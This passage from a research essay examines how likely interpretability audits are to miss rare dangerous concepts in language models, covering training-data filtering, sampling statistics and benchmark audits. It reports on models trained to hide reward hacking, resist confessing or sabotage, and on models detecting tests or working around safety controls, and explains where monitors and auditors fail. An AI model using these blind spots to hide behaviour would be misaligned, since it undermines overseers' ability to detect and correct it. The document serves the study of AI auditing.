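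(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

or about two thirds. Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology, on code and on prose did not drop significantly.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues did not report what share of documents they removed. Their filter may have been narrower than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, or general science may have been enough to answer some of the questions. The unfiltered model also had little relevant knowledge, which makes the remaining two thirds hard to interpret.

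Another of their results shows how hard it is to count dangerous documents. The classifier that did best on synthetic examples took too much compute to run on everything, so they used it only to recheck documents flagged by a classifier that needed less. Models trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones. Any estimate of how common dangerous knowledge is will depend on a classifier with similar problems.

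Counting whole documents may also be too crude. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, researchers from Anthropic and Stanford filtered individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Models with 1.8 billion parameters then needed about 7,000 times as much computation to learn medicine, but kept their abilities in related fields. Filtering tokens also gave a better trade-off between suppressing medical knowledge and preserving other abilities than removing whole documents did. One likely reason is that much of the relevant material appears in short passages within otherwise ordinary documents.

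### When removing the material leaves the ability

Hacking skills seem harder to remove from a model than biological facts. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above the previous model's 33%.

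Removing explicit material about attacks doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the new model still improved on its predecessor by 48 percentage points, compared with the 57.5 it would otherwise have gained. The removal was clearly not enough to eliminate the ability.

There are at least three possible reasons. Hacking draws on general programming and problem-solving, which Moonshot did not want to remove. The filter may also have missed relevant material. Or the model may have learned about attacks in earlier training. Maier (2026) argues in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model shares a base with its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, removing material from the later training would leave whatever the base had already learned.

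A test score can't distinguish these explanations or show which layers or directions the model uses when it hacks. If the ability comes mostly from general programming skill, an auditor who looks only for latents specific to cyberattacks could find few of them in a model that hacks very well.

Filtering has also had mixed results with toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic or otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into behaving badly than models trained with it. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge.

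Deception seems to be a tendency in this sense, though this is speculative. A model can mislead someone using ordinary words and a general understanding of people, so it might be able to deceive without having seen an example of an AI doing so. Chen, Tucker and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe how AI systems could deceive or sabotage, but they have not tested whether this helps.

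### How frequency affects encoding

If some dangerous concepts are rare, the network might encode them more weakly, learn them later or represent them in a way that linear methods miss. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) is the most controlled test. The researchers inserted two invented tasks into the training text of OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to compare pairs of arbitrary tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Because neither task was likely to occur in ordinary text, the researchers could control how often the model saw it. They varied the frequency from about 1,000 examples in every training batch down to one example in every ten batches, or one in about 42 million tokens.

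The models learned common tasks before rare ones, and larger models learned tasks that were too rare for smaller models to learn. Models that learned the comparison task encoded the hidden order linearly, along a single direction, even when the task was rare. This direction was clearer and appeared sooner when the task was more common or the model was larger.

Huang and colleagues also kept the total number of examples the same but delivered them in clumps, separated by up to 100 batches. Models did worse when the gaps were longer, seemingly because a small model partly learns from each clump, but updates for ordinary text overwrite that learning before the next clump arrives.

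To measure this, the researchers compared the direction of the updates from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the rare task. In a model with 20 million parameters, the cosine similarity averaged 0.10 and varied a lot from batch to batch. In a model with a billion parameters, it was about 0.0001, so ordinary updates hardly disturbed the rare task. This partly answers a question that the simple theory of gradient descent left open. Common features can disrupt the learning of rare ones, but less so in larger models.

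That is encouraging for auditors of large models, which should encode more of the rare concepts clearly. But even the rarest task in the experiment was about 24 times as common as a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, and the researchers caution that results could differ at more extreme frequencies.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied natural facts instead. They took 25 relations, such as the one between a country and its largest city, and looked for a single linear formula that would turn the model's vector for a subject, s, into the vector from which it predicts the answer, o:

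o ≈ Ws + b

They estimated W and b for each relation from eight examples, then used the formula to edit one subject's vector so that the model would give another subject's answer. A high success rate means the model's own processing of the relation is close to linear.

The success rate correlated strongly (0.82) with how often the subjects and their answers appeared together in the training text. It was consistently above 90% for relations whose pairs had appeared together, on average, at least about 1,000 times for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. This held whether a model reached the threshold early or late in its initial training.

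Below the threshold, a model can answer correctly about a relation without representing it in this linear way. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo 7B named the right constellation 84% of the time, but edits using the formula worked only 44% of the time. Only one other relation, between products and companies, showed a similarly large gap, so this is a serious possibility but not a general pattern.

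The thresholds are low compared with the size of modern training sets. OLMo 7B trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so 1,000 appearances is one per 2 billion tokens, and a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would be common enough. However, each threshold is an average over a whole relation, and all of the relation's pairs help the model learn the same formula. A rare concept without related pairs like these might need many more examples. The formula also describes how a model gets from one idea to another, so a poor fit doesn't mean that either idea lacks a direction.

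Merullo and colleagues also worked backwards, using how linear a name's relations were to estimate how often the name appeared in the training text. About 70% of their estimates for answers such as "The Beatles" were within a factor of ten. This could help outsiders estimate how common a dangerous subject was in a company's private training data. But the method can fail badly on rare facts. On a second model, its estimate for the constellation Boötes was 346 times too high.

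The network might also run out of well-separated directions. In the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained with strong superposition, at most about m²/2 features had long, nearly perpendicular directions, where m is the number of dimensions. For a layer of 4,096 dimensions, that limit would be about 8.4 million features.

In four families of real language models, Liu and colleagues found that the average squared overlap between output-token vectors fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, as their theory predicts. But these models have vocabularies of fewer than m²/2 tokens, so the test gives little evidence about features beyond that limit. If the limit applies to concepts too, those beyond it would be somewhat weaker and noisier, as the rarer features were in the toy networks. The study did not look at when a model learns such concepts.

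Rare features seem to be at a clearer disadvantage in studies of individual neurons than in studies of directions. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of independently trained models on the same set of about 10 million tokens. They looked for "Rosetta Neurons", pairs of neurons, one in each model, that match each other's activity better than any other neuron does. The number of these shared neurons grew as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons would have only about four times as many shared ones. The shared neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest stayed mixed.

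To explain this, Dravid and colleagues assume that the importance of the r-th most important feature is proportional to r^−β, with β above 1. Importance here means how much a feature helps the model's predictions, which depends partly on its frequency. They show that the number of features a network can isolate in single neurons then grows as N^(1/β), where N is the number of neurons. Putting this rank into the first formula gives the importance of the last feature to be isolated:

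(N^(1/β))^−β = 1/N

A network with ten times as many neurons can therefore isolate features that are a tenth as important. This looks like the inverse rule for dictionaries, with neurons in place of latents.

The limited results fit this picture. In larger models, more of the shared neurons responded to specialised text such as code and mathematics. One neuron in a model with 6.9 billion parameters picked out JavaScript almost perfectly from a mixture of programming languages. But code is not rare, and the study did not test whether models learn rare features later. A concept can also have a clear direction even if many neurons encode it together, so the finding matters more to auditors who inspect single neurons than to those who use probes or dictionaries.

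### What safety training changes

Developers can make a rare concept common and important by training a model to refuse requests about it. Suppose a dangerous technique appears 10,000 times in a model's initial training. If safety training then uses 100 million tokens and 1% of them involve the technique, it appears another million times.

Huang and colleagues' experiment suggests that this should strengthen the encoding, since more frequent tasks had clearer directions. Merullo and colleagues' finding that early and late examples count about equally also supports this conclusion. However, neither study examined safety training, and a model could learn to refuse without learning more about the technique.

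Templeton and colleagues provide more direct evidence of what a safety-trained model relies on. They asked Claude how to make methamphetamine and estimated how much each latent contributed to the word "cannot" in its refusal. A general latent for harm contributed most, and it also responds to text about credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. This fits the earlier expectation that safety training favours broad concepts over specific techniques.

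Safety training may have connected an existing concept to refusals rather than created or strengthened the latent. The latent responds to plenty of ordinary text, and the researchers did not compare Claude with an earlier version to see whether training changed it. Training may also have connected an existing concept to Claude's role as an assistant. A latent that responds to dialogue and assistants in ordinary text was also active in Claude's conversations with users. When the researchers set it to a strongly negative value, Claude described itself as a person.

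Safety training can also make dangerous knowledge harder to find. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful text produces activation vectors perpendicular to those it produced before. A probe trained on the original model would probably no longer work, and an auditor might conclude that the knowledge was gone. But when the researchers trained the model further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, it quickly began answering dangerous questions again. Models that had never seen the dangerous documents did not get better at answering these questions after the same training.

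## How likely an audit is to miss a rare concept

Even when a network encodes a dangerous concept clearly, an audit can miss it at any of five steps. The concept has to occur in the inputs the auditor runs through the network, and the detector needs a latent or a probe for it. That latent or probe has to fire, its description has to be right, and someone has to notice it among the audit's other results. The chance that the audit finds the concept is the product of the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier steps.

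### The chance that the concept occurs

Suppose a concept occurs on a share p of tokens, independently from one token to the next. The chance that it never occurs in n tokens is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn)

If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, an auditor who examines 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (exp(−0.1)). To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs enough tokens for exp(−pn) to fall to 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, n has to be about 3/p, or 3 billion tokens.

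By the same calculation, if a concept never occurs in n tokens, an auditor can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Tokens in the audit | Chance that a one-in-a-billion concept occurs | Highest plausible frequency of a concept that never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1% | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 100 million | 9.5% | 1 in 33 million |
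| 1 billion | 63% | 1 in 330 million |
| 3 billion | 95% | 1 in 1 billion |

Three billion tokens is a feasible sample, since Goodfire's engineers collected that many activation vectors in one night. But the auditor needs a larger sample than the formula gives, because mentions of a concept cluster in real text. If each document that mentions the concept does so ten times, such documents appear only once in 10 billion tokens, and the auditor needs about 30 billion tokens.

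The rule of three also assumes that the auditor would recognise every occurrence of the concept. If the detector catches only a share d of occurrences, finding none in n tokens shows only that the concept's frequency is below about 3/(dn). If the model has no latent for the concept, d is zero and finding none puts no limit on the frequency.

When the concept concerns a model's own behaviour, the auditor has to count replies instead of tokens. If a model deceives its user in one reply in 100,000, the auditor needs the model to generate about 300,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

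### Enriching the inputs

Auditors are much more likely to find a rare concept if they choose inputs where it is more common. If a concept that appears once per billion tokens is 100,000 times as common in the chosen text, it appears there once per 10,000 tokens. Auditors would then need about 30,000 tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it, and 100 million tokens would contain it about 10,000 times.

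The auditor still has to guess the right subject, because text rich in one danger is usually no richer in others. Searching 100 million tokens of ordinary text gives a 9.5% chance of finding the concept, so using all of those tokens on one guessed subject is worse than searching ordinary text unless the guess has about a one in ten chance of being right.

But the auditor can try more than one subject. At 30,000 tokens each, a budget of 100 million tokens covers about 3,300 subjects, so the auditor is more likely to run out of ideas than tokens. Broad subjects are easier to think of, but choosing one raises a rare concept's frequency less. If choosing text about crime makes one particular scheme only 100 times as common, a 95% chance of including it takes 30 million tokens, and the budget covers only three subjects that broad.

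### Latents that have not fired yet

Some latents will not fire during an audit. The auditor can count them, but can't tell which are dead and which would have fired on an input the audit didn't include. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, gives a partial answer based on the latents that fire exactly once.

Suppose the auditor runs T texts through the network, and a particular latent fires on each text with a small probability q. The chance that it fires on exactly one of the T texts is about Tq(1 − q)ᵀ. The chance that it stays silent on all of them and then fires on the next is q(1 − q)ᵀ, which is T times smaller. Adding up over all latents gives the Good–Turing estimate. If f₁ latents fired on exactly one text, the expected number of new latents on the next text is about

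f₁ / T

Anne Chao later derived a related estimate of how many latents are still waiting to fire. If f₂ latents fired on exactly two texts, the number waiting is at least about

f₁² / 2f₂

As an invented example, suppose that after a million texts, 40,000 latents have fired once and 20,000 have fired twice. The auditor should expect a latent to fire for the first time about every 25 texts, and at least 40,000 of the latents that have not fired are not dead. The true number could be far higher, because latents that fire extremely rarely barely affect either count.

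The two-population estimate for neurons also relied on cells that responded once for its information about quiet cells. In those hippocampal recordings, 113 units responded to exactly one picture and 30 to exactly two, so Chao's formula gives at least 113²/60, or about 210, responsive units among the 1,019 that never responded. The two-population model instead treats all 1,019 as responsive, and we can't tell from the counts which is right.

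Both formulas assume that the texts are independent and resemble the ones the auditor cares about. Counting texts rather than tokens helps with independence, since a latent that fires once in a document often fires again a few words later. Random misfires would inflate f₁. The formulas cover only latents in the dictionary, so they don't estimate how many concepts have no latent.

An auditor could apply the same reasoning to behaviours. If an audit of 2,000 conversations found six kinds of misbehaviour exactly once each, about one in 330 further conversations should contain a new kind.

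### When the latent stays silent

Researchers describe how well a latent matches a concept by its specificity and sensitivity. In its July 2024 updates, Anthropic defined specificity as the chance that the concept is present when the latent fires, and sensitivity as the chance that the latent fires when the concept is present. (In medicine, "specificity" instead means the share of healthy people who test negative.) If 100 passages contain the concept, and a latent fires on 40 of them and on 10 other passages, its specificity is 80% (40 of 50) and its sensitivity is 40% (40 of 100).

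Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity, because a researcher can read the passages on which the latent fires. Measuring sensitivity requires passages that contain the concept, whether or not the latent fires on them, and collecting these for a rare concept means searching a lot of text.

Anthropic's researchers tried this for four latents that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had highlighted. For each latent's concept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens, about 20 million tokens in total, and rated each snippet's relevance to the concept from 0 to 10. The researchers then checked whether the latent fired anywhere in the snippets that scored 9 or 10. The snippets contained too few examples of the Golden Gate Bridge to measure anything for that concept.

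Concepts far rarer than that famous landmark would be much harder to test. Measuring a sensitivity to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 examples. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, Claude would have to rate about 780 million snippets to find that many. An auditor could write examples instead, but Anthropic preferred natural text because a model that writes examples may not cover all the ways a concept comes up.

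The other three latents represented brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, and they did not fire on most of the relevant snippets. One passage described molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through scar tissue. Claude gave it 10 out of 10 for neuroscience, but the brain-sciences latent did not fire on any of its tokens.

Other latents often fired where the highlighted one did not. One fired near the word "brain", and a latent for the history of tourist attractions fired on every snippet that scored at least 9 for that concept. An auditor could catch more by watching a group of latents. However, the most sensitive latents were sometimes less specific, and Anthropic could not account for every clear instance of a concept even with several latents. These concepts are all common, so low sensitivity isn't limited to rare concepts.

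Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, used paraphrases to measure sensitivity without having to search for a concept. A latent that fires on a text should usually fire on a rewording with the same meaning, and its sensitivity is how often it does. They studied TopK dictionaries, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents on each input. When they enlarged a GPT-2 dictionary from 3,072 latents to 12,288 and raised k from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of the rarer latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while that of common latents stayed above 0.95.

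The researchers varied k, the number of latents that can be active at once, separately from the total number of latents, and found that k caused the drop in sensitivity. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of the rarer latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the total number made almost no difference. With a higher k, more latents score close to the cut-off, where a small change in wording can push them out. In one case, a latent ranked 128th, just inside the limit, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content. Of the active latents nearest the cut-off, 94% dropped out after paraphrasing, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it.

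Letting more of a dictionary's latents fire at once improves reconstruction and, as Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found, can keep general latents from splitting, but it seems to make the rarer latents less reliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues added a training term that keeps the latents active on a text ranked above the closest competing latents when the text is paraphrased. This raised the rarer latents' sensitivity on new texts from 0.467 to 0.555. The term helped slightly on a Qwen model and not at all on a Gemma model.

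"Rare" in this study means active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, which is at least 5 million times as common as one in a billion. The averages exclude rarer latents because there were too few examples of each. A much rarer latent isn't necessarily less sensitive, because sensitivity depends on how far its score is above the cut-off, and a rare concept can have a strong signal. Some of the latents that stopped activating after the paraphrase may have been working properly, if they represented a particular wording that the paraphrase removed.

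### Multiplying the steps

The table combines the five steps for an audit of 100 million tokens and a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. Only the first row is calculated, and the other values are illustrative guesses.

| Step | Ordinary text, general dictionary | Enriched text, same dictionary | Enriched text, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept occurs | 9.5% | about 100% | about 100% |
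| The detector has a latent or probe for it | 5% | 5% | 95% |
| The latent or probe fires at least once | 60% | 95% | 95% |
| Its label is right | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Someone notices | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| The audit finds the concept | 0.1% | 1.9% | 65% |

The 5% for the dictionary comes from applying the inverse rule to a dictionary with 12 million alive latents. Making the concept 100,000 times as common in the inputs improves the audit's chances of finding it only about 17-fold, because the dictionary probably still has no latent for it. Most of the improvement comes from replacing the dictionary with a probe or retraining it on the enriched text. Both require the auditor to guess the subject in advance, so the 65% applies only to concepts on the auditor's list.

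An audit that is likely to find each dangerous concept on a list can still have a substantial chance of missing at least one of them. If it covers 20 concepts and has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it has an 88% chance of missing at least one.

However, the steps are not independent, because a concept that is rare in the audit's text is usually rare in the dictionary's training text too. Suppose half of all concepts are common and pass each of these two steps 90% of the time, while the other half are rare and pass each 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 50% at each step, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. But if the steps are independent within each group, 81% of common concepts and 1% of rare ones pass both, which is 41% of all concepts. An audit can therefore find more concepts overall than multiplying the averages would indicate and still miss almost all the rare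 ones.

Repeated occurrences also help less than they would if a latent fired independently on each one, because absorption can stop it from firing on an entire kind of example. With an independent 60% chance of firing on each occurrence, ten occurrences would make at least one firing almost certain. The table uses 95% for enriched text, instead of 100%, to allow for absorption.

Labels also depend on earlier steps. A latent that has fired on only three texts gives a researcher little to base a description on. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three stages: breaking it into parts, describing what each part does and testing the descriptions. Rarity makes testing hard too, because a test needs examples that the researcher did not use to write the description.

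### Audits of models with planted behaviours

To test whole audits, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. With only four teams, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 99%.

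Anthropic later used automated agents instead of human teams to audit the same model. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools succeeded in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. If the runs were independent, four of them would include at least one success 43% of the time, so a larger pool should have done better than 42%. Either the runs tended to fail for the same reasons, or correct findings got lost in the pooling.

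Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more cases. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

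| What the investigator had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Large batches of the model's continuations of raw text | 58.0% |
| Large batches of messages the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Large batches of replies with a prescribed opening | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Replies from a model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

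The sparse autoencoder gave little benefit on any type of model. To use it, the researchers ran 50 general prompts through each model and listed the 50 most active latents at every token. Another language model removed latents related to syntax, then discarded tokens whose remaining latents had no common theme. The investigator received the remaining descriptions.

This design could easily miss a rare concept. A behaviour that appears only in special circumstances may not show up in 50 general prompts. The filter for a common theme might also discard a token on which one unusual latent fired among 49 ordinary ones, though the researchers did not test this. They chose the filter because without it the output was too noisy for the investigator to use.

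The dictionary did help with one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary, which had latents for AI governance and criticism of government. Three other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes each. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activation vectors in words, so the network's internal activity contained more useful information than the dictionary tool conveyed.

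In another case, the audit failed only at the last step, the investigation itself. The model wrote programs that passed particular tests without solving the underlying problem. The dictionary turned up latents for the formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this behavior, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

For a third behaviour, the trigger was missing from the inputs. Some models gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and none of the tools that read or change internal activity helped find this. But when the models wrote messages in the user's role, they produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the investigator then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The models had in effect added the trigger to the inputs themselves, so no auditor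 had to guess it. This method probably works best when the training that planted the behaviour is recent and narrow.

### Evidence lost among thousands of transcripts

Noticing was also the weak step in a test of Anthropic's own procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model from about 700 instructions. A human researcher who reviewed the results correctly classified all five models within two hours.

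Without the human researcher, the automated auditor's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had produced clear evidence against the other two, and its notes on individual transcripts were almost always right, but the evidence was lost when it combined its results across transcripts. For example, if 20 of 2,100 transcripts each score 9 points higher than they would for a harmless model, the average rises by less than 0.1 points. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

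This is the clearest case in which rarity contributed to a failure, but the rarity was in the audit's results, not in how often a concept appears in training text. Background noise also contributed, because the harmless models in the test misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues think the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with a released model.

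The number of transcripts also limits what such an audit can rule out. By the rule of three, a behaviour that never appears in 2,100 independent transcripts could still occur in up to one of every 700 similar situations. These transcripts share 700 starting points, so they are not fully independent, and the true upper limit is probably higher.

### Internal readouts in system cards

A system card is the report on a model's tests that a developer publishes when it releases the model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes large-scale monitoring of internal activity on training transcripts. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of that card, the monitoring used SAE latents chosen for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress. This approach can cover many transcripts, but only for concepts chosen beforehand.

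Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described a more open-ended method. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation vector into a description in ordinary words. A Claude-based investigator read these descriptions alongside a transcript and looked for places where the internal state of the model differed from what the model wrote. Another Claude model grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

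In some transcripts, the model left out a caveat that it internally treated as important, or made up something that it internally represented as invented. In others, it detected that it was being tested but did not mention this. Anthropic did not consider any of these findings a sign of serious misalignment.

Nobody had to name these concepts in advance, but the investigator examined only transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged, most of them from an early version of the model. The internal readout could not catch anything the monitoring had missed. If monitoring flags 30% of the transcripts in which a model hides something, even a perfect readout of those transcripts will miss the other 70%. Choosing flagged transcripts is a sensible way to get more relevant inputs, but it favours hidden states that come with visibly bad behaviour.

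The same card shows why a large sample helps. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of the model and found that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions. At a rate of one in 10,000, a behaviour would have only about a 34% chance of appearing in 4,100 independent trials, roughly the number of investigations in the card's automated audit. The real chance may be higher, because those investigations deliberately provoke bad behaviour and most contain several conversations.

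### Planted and natural behaviours

None of these audits shows that a concept escaped detection because it was rare in a network's training text. AuditBench could not have shown this, because its behaviours were common in the data used to train them into the models. Half of the 6,000 example conversations for each behaviour demonstrated it, and the alternative training method used 40,000 documents about it. The benchmark tests whether an auditor can find a behaviour that a model has learned thoroughly but does not disclose.

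Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while a behaviour that develops during ordinary training might be more diffuse. The saboteurs were also easier to detect because they were not trained to hide from an audit.

In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find. The AuditBench models were trained specifically not to confess, and a model with a natural flaw might not have had that training. The dictionary came from the original Llama model, so it may have had no latents for whatever the later training added. Natural concepts such as deception and pathogen design have been in a model since its initial training, so a dictionary could have learned them.

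The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and been penalised for confessing. Nobody knows which type a naturally misaligned model would resemble more, so neither figure reliably estimates how often an audit would catch one.
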